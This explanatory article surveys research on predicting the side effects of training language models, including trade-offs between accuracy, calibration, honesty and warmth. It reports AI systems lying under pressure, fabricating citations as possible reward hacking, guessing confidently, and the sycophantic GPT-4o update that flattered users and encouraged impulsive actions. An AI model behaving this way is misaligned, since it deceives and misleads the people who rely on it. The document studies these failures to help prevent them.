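# Can the side effects of training a language model be predicted? Trade-offs between honesty, capability and other behaviours

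## What it means to predict a side effect of training

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters. Developers set these through training rather than by hand. Training adjusts the parameters a little at a time so that the output scores better on some measure, called the training objective.

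Developers want a language model to solve problems, tell the truth, be pleasant to deal with and refuse to help with serious harm. Training for one of these qualities often changes another. A side effect is a change in behaviour that the developers did not intend, and it is a trade-off when improving one wanted quality worsens another. One example of a side effect is the alignment tax, which is the capability a model loses through safety training. Another is emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behaviour after training on narrow, flawed data.

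Developers can look for side effects by training the model and then testing it, but this requires a training run, and the tests catch only what somebody thought to test for. Predicting side effects would let developers change the recipe before training. How far prediction is possible depends partly on what counts as a prediction, which is hard to settle without knowing how training works.

### How a model is made

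Training starts with pretraining, in which developers adjust the model to predict each next token in a very large body of text. This gives the model grammar, facts and some ability to reason. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset, usually example replies for it to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own replies, a grader scores them, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The grader may be an automatic check of a maths answer or a reward model, which is a second model that predicts how people would rate the reply.

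The grader usually gives a single number that covers several criteria. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, compliance with policy, safety and user preferences. According to OpenAI, when these signals interact, they can push a model towards behaviour that nobody wanted.

The training stages all change the same parameters. A model does not store honesty and arithmetic in separate parameters, so an update meant for one can disturb the other. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats training as a sequence of stages, each with different data and a different objective, where a later stage can damage what the model learned earlier. The paper does not claim that this explains every loss. Poor data, a badly specified objective, excessive refusal, the settings of the training algorithm and the quirks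 of a benchmark (a standard test set) can also contribute.

### Honesty, accuracy and calibration

Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct, whereas honesty is a match between what someone says and what they believe. Suppose a traveller asks a station clerk when the last train leaves, and the correct answer is 23:10. A clerk who says 23:40 because he misremembers is honest but wrong. A clerk who says 23:40 even though he knows the right time is dishonest. A test that only marks answers right or wrong would give both clerks the same mark. A clerk who says "I don't know" when he doesn't know is also honest, though his answer doesn't help the traveller much.

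You can't assess calibration from a single answer. If the clerk says "I'm 90% sure" a hundred times and is right in about ninety of those cases, he is well calibrated.

The hard part of measuring a language model's honesty is finding out what it holds to be true. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses one prompt that puts the model under pressure to state a falsehood, for instance in a press statement, and several neutral prompts that ask for the same fact directly. If the neutral answers agree with each other, they count as the model's belief, and contradicting that belief under pressure counts as a lie. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, and the honesty score is lenient because it doesn't count dodging the question as lying. The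 result is still good evidence that more accurate models are not necessarily more honest.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. If a model's stated confidence is always 90% and it is right 60% of the time, its error is 0.30. The error does not measure accuracy, so a model that is right only 40% of the time has an error of zero if its stated confidence is always 40%.

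In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer questions from supplied passages. When they rewarded only correct answers, the model's calibration error was 0.37. When they added a penalty for misplaced confidence, the error was 0.03 and accuracy hardly changed (62.1% with the penalty, 63.0% without it). On six kinds of task not used in training, rewarding only correct answers raised the calibration error from 0.40 before reinforcement learning to 0.46 after it.

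### The Pareto frontier

If every model that a developer could build with a given budget were plotted by accuracy and calibration, the Pareto frontier would be the outer edge of the cloud of points. A developer can improve both qualities in a model that is below the frontier, but once the model reaches it, improving one makes the other worse.

Researchers can observe only the few points on or below the frontier that their own training recipes have reached, and they can mistake a trend across those points for a fixed trade-off. For example, in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, in several ways and tested it on AIME24, the 30 problems of a 2024 American mathematics competition.

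| Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 40.0% | 0.515 |
| Correctness and calibration in one reward | 32.8% | 0.224 |
| Separate rewards for the answer and the stated confidence | 41.6% | 0.188 |

The bottom row has better accuracy and calibration than either of the others, so neither of those recipes had reached the frontier. A reader with only the top two rows would conclude that better calibration lowers accuracy by seven points. The change that produced the bottom row was modest. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a confidence figure, and the correctness reward adjusts only the answer tokens while the calibration reward adjusts only the confidence tokens.

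The seven-point difference is somewhat doubtful because it amounts to only about two of 30 problems. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, the model trained with the joint reward scored less than one point below the accuracy-only model that also had to state its confidence (56.5% against 57.4%). Damani and colleagues, who proposed this joint reward, also found a drop of less than a point in their own experiment. A measured trade-off may therefore reflect a real limit, a flaw in the training recipe or, partly, noise.

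### What one training step does to another objective

The simplest account of how one objective disturbs another takes a few lines of mathematics. Let loss A measure how badly the model does at one thing, say refusing dangerous requests, and loss B how badly it does at another, say recalling facts. Lower is better for both. The gradient of a loss, written g, is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter rises. To lower loss A, a training step moves the parameters θ a short way against the gradient of A:

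Δθ = −η g_A

Here η is the step size. For a small move, the change in loss B is roughly the product of B's own gradient with that move:

change in B ≈ g_B · Δθ = −η (g_A · g_B)

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The step improves B as well as A if g_A · g_B is positive, and makes B worse if it is negative.

If a model has two parameters, with loss gradients g_A = (3, 1) and g_B = (−1, 2) and a learning rate of η = 0.1, a training step on loss A changes the parameters by (−0.3, −0.1). Loss A changes by −0.1 × (3×3 + 1×1), a fall of about 1.0. Loss B changes by −0.1 × (3×(−1) + 1×2), a rise of about 0.1, so there is a trade-off, but it is small compared with the improvement in A.

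It can also be avoided. Sun and colleagues remove from each safety update the part that lies along the gradients of the skills they want to keep. In the example, this means replacing g_A with (2.8, 1.4), whose product with g_B is zero. The step then lowers loss A by 0.98 instead of 1.0 and, to this degree of approximation, leaves loss B unchanged. With two objectives, such a step exists unless their gradients point in exactly opposite directions. A point where they do is called "Pareto-critical", meaning that no small step from it improves both objectives. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) presents a training method that is mathematically guaranteed to reach such points, though a better model may still exist some distance away.

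The same distinction between near and far explains how two seemingly contradictory results about calibration can both hold. Ma and colleagues' result concerns the next step of training. They prove that for an overconfident model, the direction that raises accuracy and the direction that improves calibration have a negative weighted inner product. Their derivation holds the accuracy target fixed, although an overconfident model could also close the gap between its confidence and its accuracy by getting more answers right. Damani and colleagues' result concerns the best possible end point. They prove that their joint reward is highest for a model that gives the answer most likely to be correct and states the true probability that it is correct, so perfect training would not have to sacrifice accuracy or calibration.

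The formula ignores an error of order η², according to *Reciprocity in Machine Learning* (2022), which is tolerable when steps are small. But a training run consists of many steps, and the gradients change along the way. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, safety training cut a model's score on a set of short factual questions from 3.3% to 1.6%. When they recomputed the protected directions every five steps, the score was 3.4%. When they computed them only once, it fell to 1.5%, about the same as without protection. The effect is small in absolute terms, but it is what one would expect if gradients computed at the start soon become outdated.

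In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) found that training objectives can interfere with each other even when their gradients don't conflict. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, a small open model, on mathematics problems with three rewards at once, for correct answers, a clear step-by-step layout and brevity. Accuracy ended at 0.359, compared with 0.535 when they trained the same model for accuracy alone. Yet the dot products between the objectives' gradients were mostly zero or slightly positive during training.

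Lu and Jiang also derived a version of the formula for reinforcement learning. An objective should improve at the next step if the model's current answers that score well on it also tend to score well on the combined reward. This test also failed to predict the fall in accuracy, from a peak of 0.50 to 0.36, but on a different task it correctly identified the objective that declined. It therefore has some value, but it predicts only one step, and the losses that matter to a developer build up over hundreds of steps.

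The example also shows that a side effect has to be defined relative to a stated comparison. The model's accuracy was 0.02 before training, so the three-reward run greatly improved accuracy over the starting point. It shows a loss only when compared with the accuracy-only run or with its own peak.

### Four grades of prediction

Forecasts of side effects can be sorted into four grades by how specific they are. The examples below are forecasts someone might have made before that three-reward run.

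| Grade | What the forecast states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | That some side effect will appear | "One of the wanted qualities will suffer." |
| Direction | Which behaviour will change, and which way | "Accuracy will fall." |
| Size | How large the change will be | "Accuracy will end about 0.18 below accuracy-only training." |
| Cause | Why it will happen | "The brevity reward will squeeze out the working." |

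Predicting only that a side effect will occur is of little use, because nearly every training run changes something. Predicting its direction helps a developer choose which test to prepare, and predicting its size helps them decide whether to worry. Knowing the cause matters most when a developer applies the recipe to a new model. Lu and Jiang tried ten ways of combining the same three rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and the model improved on all three objectives under eight of them. A forecast carried over from the older model would have been wrong. The grades need not come in this order, since a developer who has run the same recipe ten times may know the size of an effect very well but not its cause.

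The cause stated in the table is plausible, but brevity may be only part of the explanation. Answers in the three-reward run shrank from 989 tokens to 113, and the brevity rule rewarded any answer shorter than the running average, so the threshold kept falling. But when Lu and Jiang trained for clear layout alone, accuracy also ended very low, at 0.134, with answers more than 1,000 tokens long. An ablation run, which repeats the training with one component removed, would test this.

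A forecast recorded before training deserves more credit than an explanation found afterwards, because once the results are known, it is easy to supply a mechanism for any outcome. If accuracy had risen as the answers got shorter, one could have said that the brevity reward cut out the rambling. On the larger Qwen3-8B-Base, accuracy did rise, from 0.31 to 0.80, while the answers shrank to about a third of their length.

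Some technical methods also explain side effects rather than predict them, for the same reason. TracIn, introduced by Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, estimates how much each training example contributed to a given output. In practice, it adds up gradient products over copies of the model saved during training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that using only some of these copies may make the estimate less accurate. Because the copies exist only once the run has taken place, TracIn can help explain why a side effect occurred but cannot forecast it for that run, though lessons from one run may inform the next.

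A forecast must also beat uninformed guessing, which is often more accurate than it sounds. In 19 of the 30 runs that Lu and Jiang made on the mathematics problems with three small models, one objective declined while another improved. Always predicting such a decline would therefore have been right 63% of the time. The rule "Qwen2.5 models decline, Qwen3 does not" fits 27 of the 30 runs, but it was drawn from those same runs. Their larger models provide a fairer test. Accuracy fell on four models from several developers, including Qwen2.5-7B-Base, and rose on Qwen3-8B-Base, so the rule held for just two further Qwen models.

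A forecast of how much a behaviour will change should be compared with a simple guess, such as no change or the average change in earlier runs. A forecast that names many behaviours needs a stricter standard than one that names a single behaviour. If a test wrongly reports a change one time in twenty, testing a hundred behaviours will produce about five apparent side effects even when the training has changed none of them.

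## Scoring for accuracy and the cost to honesty

One side effect is predictable from the scoring rule before any training takes place. Most tests of language models give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so a wrong guess loses nothing. For example, a guess at a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" is certain to earn none. Training on such scores should therefore make a model guess more often instead of admitting that it doesn't know.

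Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) generalise this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods and focus on those that a model states confidently. They prove that abstaining is never the best response under right-or-wrong grading, whatever the model believes about the answer. They also checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine use such grading. The exception, WildBench, gives partial credit, though its rubric may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a falsehood.

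A model that guesses in conversation without expressing doubt conveys confidence it doesn't have, so the habit of guessing makes the model less honest as well as less well calibrated. Guessing in an exam doesn't deceive anyone, because the examiner knows the rules.

### How falsehoods arise in pretraining

The scoring rule explains why a model guesses when it is unsure. To explain why it produces plausible errors at all, Kalai and colleagues go back to pretraining and compare two tasks. One is generating statements. The other is sorting a pile of statements into valid and erroneous, where half the pile is genuine training text and half is random errors. Any language model can do the sorting, because it assigns a probability to every statement. A statement counts as valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible erroneous statements. The two tasks are linked by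 an inequality:

err ≥ 2 · err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of generated statements that are false, err_IIV (for "Is-It-Valid") is the share of the pile that the model sorts wrongly, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it sorts as valid and the share of training text those statements make up.

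The inequality holds because each kind of sorting mistake corresponds to false statements in the model's output. Suppose the model sorts a tenth of all errors as valid. Each of them has a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up more than a tenth of what the model generates. Suppose it also sorts a tenth of the genuine text as erroneous. If the model is calibrated, about a tenth of its output then consists of low-probability statements, and nearly all of these are false if errors vastly outnumber valid statements. The factor of 2 arises because about two tenths of the output is false when the model has missorted a tenth of the pile.

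Birthdays illustrate the bound. No pattern links a name to a date, so for people whose birthdays the training text never mentions, sorting true dates from false ones is close to chance, err_IIV is close to one half, and nearly every date the model states is wrong. The number of facts that appear exactly once in the training text can be used to estimate how many are missing from it. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This predicts the minimum error rate, not the actual rate, and applies only to facts that follow no pattern.

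### Assumptions and objections

The pretraining argument assumes that the training text has no errors and that the model is calibrated. Kalai and colleagues expect mistakes in real text to lead to more errors. The calibration assumption matters more, because a model that isn't calibrated can avoid the bound. For example, a program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates, so they reject the claim that hallucination is inevitable.

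The argument about scoring instead assumes that benchmark scores shape training. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the post accompanying the paper, says that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations but do motivate developers to build models that guess. In its later post on confessions, OpenAI added that some datasets reward confident guessing more than admitting uncertainty. Neither post says how much training works this way.

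*Innovation*, a 2026 paper on the mathematics of hallucination, identifies a limit in the earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala on which the 2025 argument builds. It explains that the framework treats as fact whatever the source of the training documents can contain. A model trained on Wikipedia therefore hallucinates if it produces a statement that is absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. The 2025 paper allows any division into valid and erroneous statements, but it still assumes that all the training text is valid. Its formal bound therefore leaves out falsehoods that a model copies from that text.

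A language model only ever computes the next token, but "I don't know" is also a string of tokens, and training can make it more likely on questions the model would otherwise get wrong. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), a published rebuttal, argues from the same premise that a model doesn't choose between answering and withholding an answer, so incentives change the style of what it generates but cannot remove the need to generate. However, *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports that a model trained with a reward favouring expressions of uncertainty over wrong answers abstained mainly on questions it would otherwise have got wrong. Accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2% on one factual test and from 49.4% to 60.9% on a science test, while overall accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms.

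Scoring may also be only one of several causes. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) discusses it alongside a proof that no language model can match a computable ground truth on every input, and the finding that human raters prefer replies that agree with them. The proof does not rule out a model that abstains when unsure. Raters' preference for agreement is a separate source of falsehoods, which a penalty for factual errors would not necessarily remove.

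Kalai and colleagues name missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes, but they do not use data to separate the two. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tried to do so with 900 questions and twelve versions of open models, saved at different stages of training. The rate of fabricated citations was 4.8% in models that had only been pretrained and 56.7% after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in the further-trained models but lowered it in the three original base models.

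The rise fits the incentive account, but Naboulsi had also preregistered a more specific prediction, that fabrication would rise most where it was most tempting. That pattern did not appear in the twelve models, or when three more were added. A model that has simply learned to follow instructions, and so supplies sources when a user asks for them, could produce the same figures. Naboulsi concludes that reward may play a role but that this is unproven, and that proving it would require an experiment that changes the reward during training.

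### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose to keep 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for "I don't know", and to deduct t/(1−t) points for an error. The number t is a confidence threshold, which the test states in its instructions. If a model is right with probability c, the expected score for answering is

c − (1 − c) · t/(1−t) = (c − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when c is greater than t, so answering beats abstaining exactly when the model's confidence is above the threshold.

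At 30% confidence, plain scoring makes a guess worth 0.3 points. With t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, and the guess is worth 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8. (The paper lists the penalty for this threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

| Confidence | Plain scoring | t = 0.5 (penalty 1) | t = 0.75 (penalty 3) | t = 0.9 (penalty 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 | −6.0 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
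| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The American SAT and GRE exams once had penalties of this kind, and India's engineering entrance exam has used them too. Kalai and colleagues add that the test should state the threshold openly, and that the main benchmarks, rather than a few specialised hallucination tests, should adopt such penalties. A single model can adapt to a stated threshold and do best whatever its value, whereas a hidden threshold favours a cautious model at some values and a bold one at others.

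### Two OpenAI models on the same test

OpenAI's post compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last two rows of this table are calculated from the post's figures.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Correct among questions answered | 46% | 24% |
| Points per 100 questions at t = 0.75 | −56 | −201 |

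On accuracy alone, the older o4-mini is two percentage points ahead, but it is wrong nearly three times as often. Deducting just 0.05 points per error would reverse the ranking.

Although the comparison shows what an accuracy score conceals, it can't show how scoring for accuracy affects a model, because the two models differ in more than how readily they guess. The ability to reason at length before answering doesn't seem to explain the difference, since o4-mini also reasons before it answers and declined only 1% of the questions. In OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, however, the reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview declined more questions than gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4o, perhaps because the extra reasoning helped them detect gaps in their knowledge.

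### What happens when training rewards abstention

Experiments that change the reward give better evidence. *KARL* (2026) found that reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards improved accuracy and eliminated abstention, as the scoring argument implies.

Training on the penalty formula proved harder than the algebra suggests. Earlier researchers put a randomly chosen threshold in each prompt and applied the matching penalty, but the model's rate of false answers barely changed with the threshold. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced this failure to the training algorithm. It samples a group of replies to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group with six wrong answers and two abstentions, a penalty of 1 gives each abstention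 +1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58. A penalty of 9 gives the same results, because the division cancels the size of the penalty. Most groups contained only one or two distinct reward values, so the model received almost no signal about the threshold.

He and colleagues left out the division and, to keep training stable, gradually scaled down the rewards at high thresholds. As the stated threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, their 4-billion-parameter model went from abstaining on about 19% of questions to about 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Out of 100 questions, that is roughly 16 fewer wrong answers and 14 fewer correct ones. A model given a high threshold will inevitably withhold some correct answers, because if its confidence is accurate, seven in ten of the answers it is 70% sure of are correct.

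The model had lost little of its ability. When it had to answer every question, it got 57.4% right, compared with 58.2% for a model trained with plain right-or-wrong rewards. But an accuracy of 81% is still below the requested 90%. Rewarding abstention has reduced false claims overall, but in this experiment it helped least on SimpleQA-Verified, a revised version of the factual test, where the model got only about one question in twenty right. Accuracy there fell short of the threshold by 38 points on average, compared with 39 for the model trained on plain rewards.

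### From direction to size

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, came close to directly testing how well the outcome can be predicted from the scoring rule. They trained two small models, IBM's Granite-3.3-2B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-4B, on four-option medical exam questions with "I don't know" as a fifth option. A correct answer scored 1, a wrong one scored −1, and the reward for abstaining varied between runs. If that reward is r, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when confidence is above (1 + r)/2. The second column applies this formula.

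| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Granite abstained | Qwen abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

Neither model abstains less as the reward for abstaining rises. The top row fits the algebra especially well, because a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time and so does no worse than abstaining. However, the size of the effect differs greatly between the models. With a reward of 0.3, Qwen's wrong answers fell from 27.3% before training to 10.3%, and its correct answers fell from 65.4% to 48.0%. Granite stopped answering altogether. The test set had only about 100 questions, but a gap of 59 points is too large to be explained by the small sample.

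Part of the gap was foreseeable because Granite began with about 47% of its answers correct and Qwen with about 67%, so more of Granite's answers were likely to fall below any given threshold. A developer can measure this starting accuracy before training. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which covers models that search for information, estimates how often an existing model gets each training question right and sets the reward for abstaining accordingly. *TIAR* (2026) also varies the reward with difficulty, on the grounds that a fixed reward of 0 puts the threshold at 50% for every question.

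Even knowing the model's confidence, one would not have predicted that Granite would abstain on every question. When the reward for abstaining was 0, it was right on about 71% of the questions it answered. With a reward of 0.3, answering scores better than abstaining when accuracy is above 65%, so Granite should have kept answering at least some questions. *KARL* describes a possible cause. Early in training, many groups of sampled replies contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so the updates from them favour abstaining. Once every reply is an abstention, the rewards no longer differ and learning stops.

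Training can also end with a model that never abstains. Granite almost never answered "I don't know" to open-ended mathematics problems before training, and after training with a reward of −0.25 for that answer, it abstained on 0% of them. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies that the model already sometimes produces. When Jha and colleagues first fine-tuned Granite on medical questions, a random 30% of which had "I don't know" as the answer, and then set the reward for abstaining to −0.5, it abstained on 39% of the mathematics problems.

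A developer can work out the direction of this side effect from the scoring rule, as long as the model sometimes abstains and sometimes answers. The size of the effect also depends on how confident the model is on each question and how the algorithm turns rewards into updates, which the scoring rule doesn't specify.

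## Training for warmth and the cost to accuracy

Developers can expect a scoring rule that rewards guessing to make a model guess more. They have no similar basis for predicting that training a model to be friendlier will make it less accurate, because the training objective doesn't include accuracy. If the friendly example replies contain the same facts as the originals, there is no obvious reason for the model to get more facts wrong.

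Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), of the Oxford Internet Institute, expected that training a language model to be warm would make it less accurate. They published their experiment in Nature as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They reasoned that people who want to seem kind often soften hard truths or tell white lies, so warm wording and going along with the other person tend to occur together in human text. A model trained to write more warmly may therefore also go along with the user more, especially when the right answer contradicts them.

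### Changing the tone and keeping the facts

For the 2025 preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim and colleagues drew 1,617 conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of conversations that people had with ChatGPT. The sample was spread evenly over six kinds of request. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 replies in a warmer tone. Their published instructions required GPT-4o to preserve every factual detail and change only the style. The instructions also required it to reassure users and validate their feelings, which is close to validating their opinions. The researchers compared 50 of the rewritten replies with the originals.

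They then fine-tuned five models on the warm replies: Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B and GPT-4o. They measured warmth by using an older language model to compute how much more likely a reply is after words such as "My friend said" than after "The stranger said". Warmth rose steeply during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so they tested each model after the second pass.

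The researchers tested the models on 500 questions from each of TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medical exam questions, reworded as queries about a relative), plus 125 questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. GPT-4o graded the free-text answers, and the researchers checked a sample of its grades against human judgements. In one example from the preprint, a user asks whether shop-bought vegetarian foods commonly contain hidden meat. The warm Llama-70B wrote that it was "so glad you reached out" and answered that many of them sometimes do.

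### How large the effect was

The warm models made more errors on all four tests. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average increase was 7.43 points in a regression that controlled for the model and the test. The gap changed when the researchers added a sentence about the user to the question.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
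|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Anger, happiness and closeness to the model did not significantly change the gap. The original models also made more errors when the user stated a false belief, so the table shows only the errors that warmth training added.

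Ibrahim and colleagues also report that errors rose by 60.3% in relative terms. This figure averages the percentage increases on the separate tests, so it gives a lot of weight to tests on which the original models made few errors. Suppose errors rise from 4% to 8% on an easy test and from 35% to 42% on a hard one of the same length. The relative increases are 100% and 20%, which average 60%. But the error rate rises by only 5.5 percentage points on average, and the total number of errors grows by 28%.

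The paper contains a second 60% figure, which is easy to confuse with the first. When users expressed sadness, the gap between warm and original models widened by 60%, from 7.43 to 11.9 points. The abstract gives another figure, a rise of 10 to 30 points. That range is above the average for all four tests, so it can only describe particular models and conditions. In the institute's press release, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) reported it as "up to 30% less accurate", which is a different quantity. For example, a model whose accuracy falls from 90% to 60% has lost 30 points but is a third less accurate.

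Most of the warm models seem to have kept their knowledge. They did about as well as the originals on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, although Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. Some of the extra errors are therefore better described as a loss of honesty. By the standard of the MASK benchmark, a model lies if it answers a question correctly when asked neutrally but gives the wrong answer once the user suggests it. A few answers would have changed anyway, because replies are partly random.

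### The cold control

Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained "cold" versions of Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher to 13 points lower than those of the original models. They were consistently lower than the warm models' error rates, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the comparisons. For these three models, neither the choice of conversations nor fine-tuning alone explains the warm models' loss of accuracy. Warm replies were also shorter, but this explains little of the loss, because error rates still rose by 6.99 points after adjusting for length.

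The cold-trained control doesn't fully isolate the effect of warmth. The cold models' direct, concise style may itself improve accuracy and so hide some damage from fine-tuning. According to the preprint, the researchers made the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones, so the cold data went through two rewrites and the warm data through one. The cold GPT-4o also needed a lower learning rate than the warm one. A cleaner comparison would have included models trained on the original replies.

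A test without any training gives some support to the idea that warmth caused the loss of accuracy. The researchers gave three of the original models a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation) asking for a warm manner. A prompt doesn't change a model's parameters, so forgetting can't explain any drop in accuracy. Accuracy fell less, and less consistently, than after fine-tuning, but when users stated a false belief it fell by up to 14 points for Qwen-32B and 12 for Llama-70B.

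### A challenge from smaller models

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) ran the missing comparison in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They rebuilt the ShareGPT dataset at about ten times the size and trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, each once on the original replies and once on warm rewrites. The table shows the average change in score across TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA, calculated from their results.

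| Model | Trained on original replies | Trained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4.3 points | −6.0 points |
| Qwen3-8B | −5.7 points | −6.3 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 (a small version) | −9.0 points | −5.3 points |

Fine-tuning lowered test scores by about six points on average, whether or not the replies were warm. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between training data made up of long chats and tests made up mostly of single factual questions. *Side Effects of Character Training*, an anonymous preprint on one 7-billion-parameter model, contains a similar pattern. Training for a "loving" character lowered the model's "goodness" score, but so did training for each of the nine other characters besides goodness itself, including a mathematical one.

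The two experiments conflict less than it seems from their titles. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold control only on models with 32 billion parameters or more, and the only model that lost general knowledge in their experiment was the smallest. Small models may lose accuracy after any training on old chat logs, while larger ones lose it only when the replies are warm. Training a large model on the original replies would test this, but neither group did.

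Shi and colleagues' tests were also poorly suited to detecting an increase in sycophancy. Before fine-tuning, their three models gave the non-sycophantic answer only 4% to 6% of the time, so they had very little room to get worse.

Shi and colleagues also trained the same models on 4,803 examples from the same kinds of task as the tests. Warm training on this data lowered the average score on the three factual tests by less than one point, but it lowered the models' honesty scores on MASK by 23, 9 and 13 points. Models trained on the same prompts, but with a tone chosen to suit each kind of task, scored between 7 and 29 points higher on MASK than the warm ones. Training a model to be warm on every occasion therefore seems to make it less honest in a way that accuracy tests don't detect. In the ShareGPT experiment, however, the warm models scored higher on MASK than those trained on the original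 replies.

Shi and colleagues did not clearly reproduce the extra loss of accuracy with emotional users either. When they added emotional statements to TriviaQA questions, the warm Llama lost 5 points and the original 4, while the warm DeepSeek lost 1 and the original 4. However, these figures average over four emotions, and Ibrahim and colleagues had found a significantly wider gap between warm and original models only for sadness.

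The effects of training for warmth depend on how developers construct the data. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) made four models warmer and more resistant to harmful requests by training them on data that paired disagreeable users with warm, calming replies.

It is unclear how far these findings apply to the leading models of 2026. Ibrahim and colleagues tested five models from 2024. Shi and colleagues used the newer Qwen3, but they warn that results from models of the size they tested may not carry over to larger ones. Both groups also relied mainly on questions with clear answers. Questions about a marriage or a career often have no correct answer to check against, so an error rate can't measure the harm that too much agreement might do. Commercial developers may also balance warmth and accuracy better than a short round of imitation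 training does.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A year before the Nature paper appeared, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it made the model sycophantic. As well as flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account.

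The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says memory can worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

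Some invented numbers show how a new signal can do this. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid reply at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while users' ratings score them at 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings make up a share w of the total reward, the flattering reply wins when

0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w > 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w

which is true when w is above one third. Below that share, the candid reply still scores higher. The direction of the pressure is clear from the start, but a developer who doesn't know the scores can't tell where the balance will tip. Several small changes that each stay below the tipping point might also cross it together.

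OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their responses with those of users on the old one. The A/B result was weak evidence, because such tests count thumbs-up ratings among their measures. If people give flattering answers a thumbs-up, flattery will improve a model's results.

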